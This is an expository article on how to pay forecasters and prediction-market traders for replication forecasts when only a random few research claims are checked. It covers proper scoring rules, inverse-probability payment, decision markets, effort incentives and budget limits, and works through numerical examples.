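# Paying forecasters of research quality when only a random few claims are checked

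## The problem: many forecasts, few replications

Replication forecasting means asking people, before anyone repeats a study, how likely its result is to recur. Since 2012 psychologists and economists have run such exercises alongside large projects that repeat published experiments, and they have usually paid the forecasters according to how the repeat experiments came out. A researcher can forecast a result in a few minutes, while repeating the study can take months and hundreds of new participants, so it is feasible to collect forecasts on thousands of findings but not to test that many. Theoretical work and a few trials with real money have examined how to pay forecasters when nobody is likely to test their forecasts.

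### What it takes to check a claim

A claim is one testable statement taken from a piece of research, for instance that people who write down a savings plan save more than people who do not. A forecast is a probability, such as 0.7, that the claim will pass a check. The check is a costly test chosen by the organisers, such as an expert audit, a re-run of the original analysis or, in most of the work so far, a direct replication. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) defines a direct replication as a study that tests the original hypothesis on newly collected data with a very similar design and analysis. It uses the common criterion for a pass, which is that the effect must point in the original direction and have a p-value below 0.05. This means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce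 a result at least that strong less than one time in twenty. Once the result is in, the organisers resolve the forecasts, which means they compare each one with the result and pay accordingly.

Re-running old analyses has become cheap. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model work through the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and the workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. But a re-run can only show whether the published numbers follow from the data. Testing whether the effect appears in other people requires recruiting new participants. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects that in the near term only replications of computational studies with shared data will be automated.

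SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, started in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, who analysed 3,900 papers (The New York Times, 2026). According to the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that works on research transparency, replications with new data tested 274 claims from 164 papers, about 4% of the total. The results came out seven years after the programme began.

Replications need large samples because published effects tend to shrink when studies are repeated. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that 49% of the 164 papers replicated, and that the typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 originally to 0.10 in the replications. By the standard sample-size formula, a study needs about 160 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 1,050 for one of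 0.10. Because money and researchers' time are scarce, Davis-Stober, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) ask in *How can we make sound replication decisions* what scientists should weigh when they decide whether to replicate a finding at all.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated the methods that SCORE used to judge success and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study plus one replication often provide too little information for a firm verdict. Forecasters therefore need to predict the result of the replication, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that an effect is real, and the replication has a 90% chance of finding the effect if it is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The right forecast is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56.

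### Paying for an honest probability

A poorly chosen payment formula rewards exaggeration. If the organisers pay $10 times the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects $5.80 (0.7 × $7 plus 0.3 × $3). Reporting 1 raises the expected payment to $7. Everyone who thought one outcome more likely would report it as certain, and the organisers would learn only which outcome each person favoured.

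A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. In the definition that Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give, a rule is proper if no report brings a higher expected payment than the forecaster's true probability, and strictly proper if every other report brings a lower one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it fails. Lower is better, so organisers can pay, say, $10 × (1 − Brier score). Here is what a forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect from four different reports:

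| Report | Score if the claim holds up | Score if it fails | Expected score | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $7.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | $7.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | $7.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | $7.00 |

The same holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

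The report doesn't affect the term *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the claim is. The other term is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive everywhere else, but it rises very slowly at first as *r* moves away from *p*. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 costs two and a half cents out of ten dollars. So forecasters always do best by reporting *p* exactly, but they lose very little by being slightly careless.

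### A market maker and one trade

A scoring rule pays each forecaster separately. In a prediction market, forecasters trade with a common pool, and the price combines what they know. A "yes" share pays $1 if the claim replicates and nothing if it fails, so a price of 55 cents is, with some caveats, a forecast that the claim has a 55% chance of replicating.

With only a few dozen traders and many claims, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller. Most replication markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. The usual design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which raises the price as people buy "yes" shares and lowers it as they sell. If *s* is the number of shares that the program has sold so far, net of those it has bought back, the price is

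*e*^(*s*/*b*) / (*e*^(*s*/*b*) + 1),

where the organisers choose *b*. A large *b* makes the price slow to move.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set *b* to 100 and gave each participant $100 to trade with. A trader who then spends $10 on a claim priced at 50% gets about 19 shares and moves the price to about 55%. If the claim replicates, the shares pay $19; if it fails, the trader loses the $10. A trader who thinks the claim has a 70% chance of replicating, and does not mind risk, has reason to keep buying until the price reaches 70%, because up to that point each share costs less than the 70 cents it is worth to them. Moving the price from 50% to 70% costs about $51 and buys about 85 shares. Spending the entire $100 on one claim would push its price to 82%.

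This again works like a scoring rule. As Wang and Yu explain, each trader in effect receives the score of the new price minus the score of the price they found, where the score is *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Moving a price from 0.5 to 0.7 earns about $34 if the claim replicates and loses about $51 if it fails, so a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain about $8. The organisers cover traders' net gains, but their loss on a yes-or-no claim that opens at 50% cannot exceed *b* times the natural logarithm of 2, here about $69.

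### Betting on science

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions reward people for being popular instead of for being right. He proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims and that the market odds be treated as the public consensus. *Social Epistemology* published the paper in 1995. One of its examples is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed during his lifetime. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he would be proved right, and his opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet against it.

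Hanson also saw that judging a claim might cost more than the bets on it could support, and suggested an "audit lottery". Suppose two people have bet a total of $10 on a question, the judge charges $5, and the rules let the judge take at most a tenth of the pot. The organisers gamble the $10 for a chance at $50. If they win, every bet grows fivefold and a tenth of the pot covers the judge's fee. If they lose, the bets are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. A small market could then afford careful judging some of the time, although Hanson noted that people's dislike of risk limits how far this method can be taken.

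### The record when nearly everything gets checked

The first large trials avoided the cost of checking claims by using replication projects that were going ahead anyway. Dreber and colleagues opened markets on 44 psychology studies in two batches, in 2012 and 2014, with 47 and 45 active traders. Replicators finished 41 of the 44. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 29 of the 41, or 71%. The simple average of a survey that the same people filled in before trading was right on 58%. Traders waited about five months after the markets closed to be paid.

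Three similar projects followed, and *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled all four. The combined data cover 103 findings, 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. Final prices fell on the right side of 50% for 75 of the 103 findings (73%), and the correlation between price and outcome was 0.581, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.70. The surveys did a little worse, at 66% and 0.564. About two thirds of the eventual reduction in price error came within the first hour of trading.

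Most of the wrong forecasts were too optimistic. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, but so did 25 of the 72 with a higher price. The mean price was 63%, while only 49% of the findings replicated. Some of this apparent optimism may be due to the replications, since the two earliest projects had samples small enough to miss some real effects. Still, a low price in these data was good evidence that a finding would fail to replicate, while a high price was much weaker evidence that it would succeed.

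Chandrashekar and colleagues studied forecasts for replications of 28 experiments from classic, much-cited articles in social psychology and decision making. Students and early-career researchers, coordinated from the University of Hong Kong, ran the replications. Two rounds of markets, in December 2019 and September 2020, drew 64 and 50 traders with $50 each. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, but with so few studies the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.69, so the traders may have had almost no skill or more than those in the earlier projects showed. The correlation was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second. Eight of the studies were harder to forecast because their success criteria combined several tests. The team had not registered its analysis plan in advance.

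| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Price on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, three journals | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% |
| All four, from Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% |
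| Classic experiments, from Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 0.70 | 64% |

(The first row has 40 findings where Dreber and colleagues had 41 results, because one lacked survey data.)

These percentages are less impressive when compared with a simple rule. In the economics project, predicting success for every finding would have been right exactly as often as the market. For the 28 classic experiments, the same rule gets 16 right, and the market got 18. The market's Brier score there was 0.22, while a constant forecast of 0.57, the actual replication rate, would have scored 0.245, though nobody knew that rate beforehand.

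Gordon and colleagues report that, in the pooled data, about 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with about 28% of the rest. These rates imply that a person who predicted replication only for findings at or below 0.005 would have been right about 75 or so of the 103 outcomes, the same number as the markets. The market prices do carry more detail than this rule, since they correlate more strongly with the outcomes (0.581 against 0.456), but much of what the traders knew was probably already in the original papers.

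So the benchmark for any design that checks only a few claims is a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6, achieved by forecasters who knew that nearly every claim would be settled fairly soon.

### When most forecasts will never settle

Forecasters have less reason to work at a forecast when they don't know that the claim will be checked. A forecaster who has skimmed an abstract might say 0.5, and an hour with the full paper might move them to 0.7 or 0.3. Under the $10 Brier payment, that hour raises their expected pay from $7.50 to $7.90 if the claim is certain to be checked. If only one claim in a hundred is checked, and forecasts on the others pay nothing, the hour adds 0.4 cents. The odds were similar in the Replication Markets project, which began asking forecasters about 3,000 claims in 2019.

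Dreber and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their first batch, where some replications were unfinished when payment was due. They settled those claims at the market price, so traders' earnings on them depended on what other traders thought.

Organisers can respond in broadly three ways. They can check everything, which requires a much larger verification budget or far fewer claims. They can check nothing and pay forecasters according to how their reports relate to one another, which is known as peer prediction. Or they can collect forecasts on all the claims, check a few chosen at random, and pay forecasters only for their forecasts on those. Dreber and colleagues, citing Hanson, suggested the random draw in 2015 for studies that are very costly to repeat, such as large field experiments.

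## Theory: why a random draw keeps every forecast honest

A random draw lowers what forecasters can expect to earn, but it doesn't change which report earns them most. Suppose the organisers will check a claim with probability *q*. If they check it they pay the score *S*, and otherwise they pay nothing. The forecaster's expected payment is then

*q* · E[*S*],

where E[*S*] is the expected payment if a check were certain. Multiplying every option by the same positive number leaves the best option where it was. Under a strictly proper scoring rule the true probability maximises E[*S*], so it also maximises *q* · E[*S*], whether *q* is 0.9 or 0.001.

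The argument also applies to thousands of claims, because a forecaster's total expected pay is the sum of the expected pay on each one. This holds even when the draws are not independent, so the organisers can draw exactly 60 claims out of 3,000 instead of deciding at random for each claim separately. The argument assumes that forecasters care only about expected pay, and not about risk or the effort of forecasting.

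### Restoring the size of the incentive

Drawing 60 claims out of 3,000 gives each a check probability *q* of 0.02. The forecaster in the earlier example believes the probability is 0.7 and faces a payment of $10 × (1 − Brier score). The organisers can leave that payment as it is, or they can use inverse-probability payment, which divides it by *q* and so multiplies it by 50 here.

| Report | Expected pay if a check is certain | Expected pay at *q* = 0.02 | Pay × 50, if checked and the claim holds up | Pay × 50, if checked and the claim fails | Expected pay at *q* = 0.02 with pay × 50 |
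|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | 15.0 cents | $375 | $375 | $7.50 |
| 0.7 | $7.90 | 15.8 cents | $455 | $255 | $7.90 |
| 0.9 | $7.50 | 15.0 cents | $495 | $95 | $7.50 |

With the ordinary payment, 0.7 is still the best report, but it earns less than a cent more than 0.5 on average. Dividing the payment by *q*, the chance that a claim is checked, brings the difference back to 40 cents, since (1/*q*) · *q* · E[*S*] = E[*S*]. The audit lottery that Hanson described in 1990 relies on the same arithmetic, since its fivefold gamble, if fair, succeeds one time in five.

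Inverse-probability payment saves money on checks but not on payments to forecasters. This forecaster costs the organisers $7.90 per claim on average, the same as if they checked every claim, and a similar forecaster who covered all 3,000 claims would cost about $24,000. Organisers with less to spend can start from less than $10, but the incentive shrinks in proportion.

### Honest on every claim, careful on some

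Organisers often have good reason to check some claims with a higher probability than others, for example when one needs a week of computing and another needs a year of fieldwork. If they announce a check probability of 0.06 for the first claim and 0.01 for the second, and use the ordinary score for both, a forecaster still does best by reporting the true probability of each claim.

Forecasters won't give the two claims equal care, though. An hour of reading that would earn an extra 40 cents if a check were guaranteed adds an average of 2.4 cents on the first claim and 0.4 cents on the second, so anyone short of time will read about the first. The organisers would then get an honest but poorly researched forecast on the claim they were least likely to check.

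*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the problem to that of a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will prepare for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its mark by that chance. For forecasts, dividing by *q* makes the hour of reading worth 40 cents on both claims.

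Organisers may want forecasters to take more care over some claims than others. If one claim matters three times as much as another, they can multiply its payment by three after dividing by *q*. They can then set each claim's check probability according to the cost of checking it, and its multiplier according to how hard they want forecasters to work on it.

### What the draw has to satisfy

The derivation assumes that *q* is positive and unrelated to the result of the check. In practice, this assumption can fail in several ways.

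Every claim needs some chance of being checked. At *q* = 0, every report earns nothing, and dividing by *q* is impossible. Organisers can break this condition by accident. If forecasters know that nobody will ever pay to repeat a ten-year field study, they have no reason to think about claims from such studies, even if the rules include them in the draw.

Forecasters must also be unable to predict which claims will be drawn. If the organisers pick their 60 claims in advance and the list leaks, the check probability for anyone who has seen it is 1 on those 60 claims and 0 on the other 2,940, where a random number pays as well as a considered forecast. The simplest protection is to draw the claims after forecasting closes, using a source of randomness that outsiders can verify. Hanson's 1990 design gave this job to a separate "randomness checker".

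The hardest condition to meet is that selection must be unrelated to the truth, given what the forecaster knows. For example, a pool of 10,000 claims might contain 5,000 that are easy to check and 5,000 that are hard. Each easy claim has a 0.06 probability of being checked, and 60% of them would hold up. Each hard claim has a 0.01 probability of being checked, and 40% would hold up. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart should believe that any given claim has a 50% chance of holding up. But the organisers will check about 300 easy claims, of which 180 hold up, and 50 hard ones, of which 20 hold up, for a total of 200 successes in 350 checks. Since forecasters are paid only for checked claims, the most profitable report is 200/350, or 0.57.

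More generally, if the forecaster believes *p*, and the chance of a check is *w*₁ for a claim that would hold up and *w*₀ for one that would fail, the best report is

*p* *w*₁ / (*p* *w*₁ + (1 − *p*) *w*₀).

In the example, *w*₁ is 0.04 and *w*₀ is 0.03. The formula is the yes-or-no case of a result that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to explain why judging forecasters only on extreme events is misleading. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared an ideal forecaster with one who exaggerated by adding 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the exaggerator's was 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

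Two remedies work in the example with easy and hard claims. The organisers can publish each claim's check probability, which lets forecasters tell the two kinds apart and report 0.6 for easy claims and 0.4 for hard ones. Or they can divide each payment by that claim's own check probability, *q*. The 180 easy successes then count for 180/0.06 = 3,000 and the 20 hard ones for 20/0.01 = 2,000, a total of 5,000. The failures also total 5,000, so the best report returns to 0.50. Dividing every payment by the average check probability, 0.035, would leave the best report at 0.57.

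Neither remedy helps when the organisers don't know the probabilities. Suppose they draw claims fairly, but researchers with shaky results are slow to share their materials. Replicators then finish 90% of the checks on claims that would hold up and 60% of the checks on claims that would fail. A forecaster who thinks a claim has a 0.5 chance of holding up does best to report 0.6. In the psychology markets of 2012 and 2014, this could have had little effect, because replicators finished 41 of 44 studies. The distortion could be larger in a project that loses a third of its checks, so its organisers would do well to decide in advance how to settle forecasts on unfinished ones.

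The same difficulty is central to a dispute over futarchy, Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their consequences. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight points out that a market whose bets count only if B happens gives the probability of A given B, not the effect of doing B. For example, people with high vitamin D live longer partly because they tend to be richer and thinner, and a market on their survival would reflect those differences too. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, recommends letting people with inside knowledge of the decision trade, and announcing the decision's timing just beforehand, so that traders need not fear that the decision will rest on information they lack. Hanson adds that prices conditional on random decisions also avoid the problem. Replication projects can usually choose claims at random much more easily than governments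 can randomise policy.

### When forecasts decide what gets checked

Forecasters who know in advance that their forecasts will affect which claims are checked can change those forecasts to influence the choice. This is a problem for an organiser who, once the forecasts are in, might prefer to check the claims that forecasters doubt most or find most promising instead of drawing at random. One field project did let prices choose the studies to replicate. Lerch and colleagues note that sorting cases by the forecast, unlike sorting them by the outcome, causes no trouble when evaluating existing forecasts. A set of markets whose prices help determine which option is chosen, and so which market pays, is called a decision market.

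Suppose the organisers run markets on two claims, check only the one with the lower price, and refund all bets on the other. Claim A is at 50% and claim B is at 60%. The last trader to bet agrees with the price of A but knows that B should be at 90%. If the trader raises B to 90%, A still has the lower price, so the organisers check A and refund the bets on B, and the trader earns nothing for valuable information.

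The trader can expect to earn more by lying, which means raising B to 90% but also pushing A up to 91%, so that B is the cheaper claim. With the market maker described earlier and *b* set to 100, the trader then expects to gain about $23 on B. The trader overpaid for the shares in A, but the organisers refund them. The trader needs about $310 up front, and the organisers end up with a price of 91% for A, which the trader considers a coin toss.

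Adding some randomness doesn't cure this by itself. Here is what the trader can expect if the organisers check the cheaper claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1:

| Design | Honest: B to 90%, A stays at 50% | Dishonest: B to 90%, A to 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the cheaper claim, ordinary pay | $0 | $23 |
| Check the cheaper claim with probability 0.9, ordinary pay | $2 | $15 |
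| Check the cheaper claim with probability 0.9, pay divided by the check probability | $23 | −$33 |

In the last row, the lie still leaves A with only a 10% chance of being checked, but the trader's gains and losses on A are now ten times as large, so the expected loss on A is the full $56. That outweighs the gain on B. Honest trading earns $23 no matter how unlikely a check of B becomes.

Inverse-probability payment, which divides the payment by the probability *q* that a claim is checked, is needed to keep forecasts honest when *q* depends on the forecasts. In the simple random draw, *q* is fixed in advance, so forecasts are honest even without the division, which only makes the incentive larger.

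Chen and colleagues give an example in which the lie also leads to a worse decision. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market thinks is more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because only the unchanged wind price is scored. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company makes the worse investment, solar, and pays the expert for correcting the solar price.

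Forecasters who receive a separate score, instead of trading, are also tempted to steer the choice towards whatever is easiest to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If a forecaster reports honestly, the first option is chosen and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first option, the second is chosen and the expected score improves to about 0.19 (lower is better). The false report goes unscored because the first option was not chosen.

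### Every option must be possible

Chen and colleagues worked out which designs avoid these manipulations. In their model, an organiser looks at the final forecasts and gives each option a probability of being chosen. They proved that such a market can be strictly proper only if every option has a probability above zero, whatever the final forecasts are. They also proved that for any selection rule that meets this condition, some payment formula makes the market strictly proper.

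To keep forecasts honest, every claim must have some chance of being checked, whatever the final prices. Suppose that for some final set of prices, claim K has no chance of a check, and that two forecasters agree about everything except K. Pay can depend only on results that the organisers observe, and they will never observe K's, so both forecasters expect the same pay from any report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

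The other half of the proof uses inverse-probability payment. If the organisers check claim *k* with probability *q*ₖ and then pay *S*ₖ/*q*ₖ, the expected total is

Σ *q*ₖ · (1/*q*ₖ) · E[*S*ₖ] = Σ E[*S*ₖ].

The check probabilities cancel out of a forecaster's expected pay, because the organisers divide the payment for a checked claim by the probability of checking it. A forecaster can still change these probabilities by moving prices, but gains nothing by doing so, and expects the same pay as in separate markets where the organisers check every claim. Chen and colleagues showed that every strictly proper design must divide the part of the payment that depends on the draw by the check probability, though it may add a part that doesn't depend on the draw.

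The guarantee covers a trader who thinks only about the pay for the current forecast. Someone who trades several times may still profit by misleading others and correcting the price later, as they can in ordinary prediction markets.

The organisers don't need to publish their selection rule in advance. They can look at the final prices, choose any probabilities above zero, make the draw and divide the payouts by those probabilities, provided that forecasters trust them to do so. That trust may be hard to earn. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses markets to choose between two software developers. To keep the markets honest, the manager must sometimes hire the developer who is expected to be slower, and they concede that no one would believe a promise to do that. Random checks are easier to believe in, because an organiser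 who checks a second-choice claim uses part of the verification budget less well but still learns whether the claim holds up.

Organisers who insist on always taking the best option get less from the alternatives to a random draw. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert whose recommendation the client always follows. Payment can then elicit an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value, but no other detail of the forecast, because rewarding anything else would encourage the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict over options that are good. The workable payment schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. That suits a firm with one decision to make, but not organisers who want a probability for each of 3,000 claims. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*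 (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a related quantity that everyone can observe whichever option is chosen. For research claims, organisers would need a cheap test they could run on every claim, and the forecasts would be useful only to the extent that the test predicts replication.

### Small probabilities and large losses

Dividing payments by a small check probability makes them large. The organisers' maximum loss on a checked claim rises from $69 to about $3,470 at a check probability of 0.02, and to about $69,000 at 0.001. Their expected cost is no higher, but they must have enough money to cover a loss of that size if it occurs.

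The most the organisers can lose across a whole project depends on how they draw the claims. If all 3,000 claims have the same check probability and the organisers draw exactly 60, they can lose at most 60 × $3,470, or about $208,000, the same limit as if they checked all 3,000 at ordinary stakes. With unequal probabilities, they can lose more. Suppose half the claims have a check probability of 0.03 and half 0.01, which still makes 60 checks on average. If they drew 60 claims that all came from the second half, they could lose twice as much.

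Chen and colleagues (2011) state that the organiser's possible loss has no upper limit if the selection rule lets some option's probability come arbitrarily close to zero. Organisers who want to check the most interesting claims nearly all the time must therefore hold more money in reserve. Chen and colleagues also show how to choose the probabilities to fit a fixed budget. The lowest probability an option can have is the most that its market could cost at ordinary stakes, divided by the budget. Organisers can then give the remaining probability to the option they most want to check.

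Suppose the organiser will check one of four claims, with a maximum cost of $69 each and a budget of $500. Each claim then needs at least a 0.14 probability of being checked. These minimums add up to 0.55, and the organiser can give the remaining 0.45 to the claim they most want to check, raising its probability to 0.58. With a budget of $250, the four minimums would add up to more than 1, and the organiser would have to lower the stakes.

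### Trading shares that may never pay

Inverse-probability payment also multiplies what traders can lose. For the earlier trade that moved a price from 50% to 70%, a check probability of 0.02 raises the possible gain from $34 to about $1,680 and the possible loss from $51 to about $2,550. Organisers would have to take large deposits in advance or collect debts from traders who lost.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version that works with ordinary share trading. Traders buy "yes" and "no" shares at the market maker's usual prices and pay at once. If the organisers check the claim, each winning share pays 1/*q* dollars, here $50. All other shares are worthless, including every share in an unchecked claim, and nobody gets a refund.

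Prices keep their usual meaning. To a trader who believes 0.7, a "yes" share is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $50, or 70 cents. Wang and Pfeiffer proved that, with this payout per share, any trade has the same expected profit as the corresponding forecast under the scoring-rule design. What differs is how the profit is spread over the possible results. Here is the move from 50% to 70% in both versions:

| What happens | Chance, for a trader who believes 0.7 | Scoring-rule version | Share version |
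|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 98% | $0 | −$51 |
| Check, and the claim holds up | 1.4% | +$1,680 | +$4,190 |
| Check, and the claim fails | 0.6% | −$2,550 | −$51 |
| Expected profit | | about $8 | about $8 |

The share version is easier to run with the public because traders cannot lose more than the purchase price. The organisers bear the risk instead, since they charge ordinary prices but multiply payouts by fifty, and traders can keep buying. If traders push the price to 99% and the claim then passes its check, the organisers lose about $22,600 on it, before counting their income from other claims. The scoring-rule version limits that loss to about $3,470. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that no reserve fixed in advance is certain to cover the share version's losses.

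A leaked draw would be especially expensive here. Buying one "yes" and one "no" share in the same claim costs $1, and the pair pays $50 if the organisers check the claim, whatever the result. This is a fair bet for someone who knows nothing about the draw, but someone who has seen the list can turn each dollar into $50 as often as they like, because buying pairs leaves the price unchanged.

These pairs also offer a way to pass the risk on. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest bringing in insurers, who would sell such pairs without taking a view on the claims. In the example, an insurer would receive the $51 that the trader spent and owe about $2,550 if the organisers check the claim. If the claim holds up, the organisers owe the trader about $4,240, of which they pay about $1,680 after the insurer's contribution, the same as in the scoring-rule version. For the audit lottery, Hanson similarly suggested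 that investors could protect themselves by betting on the other side of the same gamble. Wang and Pfeiffer expect that real insurers would charge for the service.

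## Theory: effort, capped payments, risk and prizes

A forecaster who glances at a title and reports 0.5 may be honest, because honesty only requires reporting what one believes. Checking a random few claims does not in itself give forecasters a reason to study a claim before forming a belief. They have that reason only if studying it raises their expected pay by enough to justify the effort.

### How often must the organisers check?

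Suppose that studying a claim costs the forecaster *c* in time and trouble. On a checked claim, the organisers pay *B* times a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − Brier score, so *B* is the most they can pay. Let Δ be the amount by which studying improves the expected score. If the organisers check the claim with probability *q*, studying raises expected pay by *qB*Δ. It is worth the trouble when

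*q* ≥ *c*/(*B*Δ).

Under the Brier score, Δ is the average squared distance that studying moves the forecast. If studying moves the forecast from 0.5 to either 0.72 or 0.28, the expected score improves by about 0.05. If studying costs $5 and *q* is 0.02, *B* must be at least $5,000. With a cap of $500, the organisers would have to check a fifth of all claims. With a cap of $50, the forecaster would gain only $2.50 from $5 of work, even if the organisers checked every claim.

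Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derived the same threshold for students who grade one another's work. A teaching assistant regrades a few assignments chosen at random, and students earn more when they agree with the assistant. The lowest check probability that works equals the effort of careful reading divided by the gain from it when an assignment is checked.

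Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, point out that the reward is often fixed in practice, for instance as a share of the course mark, which leaves only the check probability to adjust. They show that letting this probability depend on the grade a student reports can save checks. Suppose 70% of assignments are good, students and the assistant each judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward for agreeing with the assistant is worth ten times the effort of reading. Under their conditions, a single check probability for all reports must be at least 62.5%. If the probability can vary, it is enough to check 25% of "good" grades and 49% of "bad" ones, or about 33% on average. Students in this model earn nothing without a check, so checking "bad" grades more often makes it more rewarding to find a bad assignment. The saving is harder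 to get with probability forecasts, because a check probability that depends on the report can change which report earns the most.

### What effort costs the organisers

If *q* is lower, *B* must be proportionally higher, so random checking saves money on checks but not on forecasters' effort. If ten forecasters each put $5 of work into each of 3,000 claims, the pay must cover $150,000 of work, however few claims the organisers check.

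Most of the $80 doesn't pay for effort, because a forecaster who reports 0.5 without reading anything expects $75. The organisers could subtract $3,750 from every payment on a checked claim, but then someone who had said 0.72 about a claim that failed would owe them about $1,340. If the organisers can't charge forecasters, careless ones will always earn something. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* analyses how to minimise expected pay under this restriction, using the example of a biased coin toss whose result the forecaster can learn at a cost. If the coin were fair and learning the result cost $5, the organisers would have to pay $10 for a right answer, because a guess would already earn half of that on average.

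A different payment formula can motivate effort for less money. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe a rule that pays the full amount if the forecaster is on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. In the example above, reading raises the chance of being on the right side from 50% to 72%, so *B* can fall from $5,000 to about $1,100 and expected pay from $80 to about $16. However, a forecaster who believes 0.75 earns the same by reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so the organisers reliably learn only which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

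When checks are rare, large payments are necessary under any formula. Suppose that reading settles a 50:50 claim with probability *p* and otherwise teaches the forecaster nothing. If a check is certain, the smallest cap on payments that makes reading worthwhile is 2*c*/*p*, where *c* is the forecaster's cost of reading. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives this minimum for a single task. If *c* is $5 and *p* is one half, the cap is $20 when every claim is checked and $1,000 when the organisers check only 2% of claims.

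To use the cheaper formulas, organisers also need to know what forecasters believe before they start reading, because the payment formula has to change at that initial belief. Organisers with 3,000 varied claims rarely know this. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that when organisers know only a range of things a forecaster might learn, the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each the best choice in some situations.

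### Rare checks and large penalties

Economists who study law enforcement know this trade-off between frequency and size well. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) considers offenders who care only about the expected fine. A 2% chance of a $5,000 fine deters them as much as a certain fine of $100, and catching one offender in fifty is cheaper than catching them all, so the state does best to make convictions very rare and fines very large.

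Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, but note that it can't exceed the offender's wealth. If the harm is $100 and offenders own $1,000, catching fewer than one in ten leaves the expected fine below the harm. Limited liability restricts forecasting projects in the same way. Forecasters who pay no deposit can't lose anything, so the incentive must come entirely from rewards, and *B* can't exceed what the organisers can pay.

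Dislike of risk strengthens Becker's case for rare, large fines, because a small chance of ruin deters cautious people more than its average cost suggests. It weakens the case for rare, large rewards, because a cautious forecaster values a 2% chance of $5,000 at less than $100. Even for fines, Polinsky and Shavell are more moderate than Becker, because they count the burden of risk on offenders as a harm to society. The more people dislike risk, the more Polinsky and Shavell favour smaller fines and more frequent checks.

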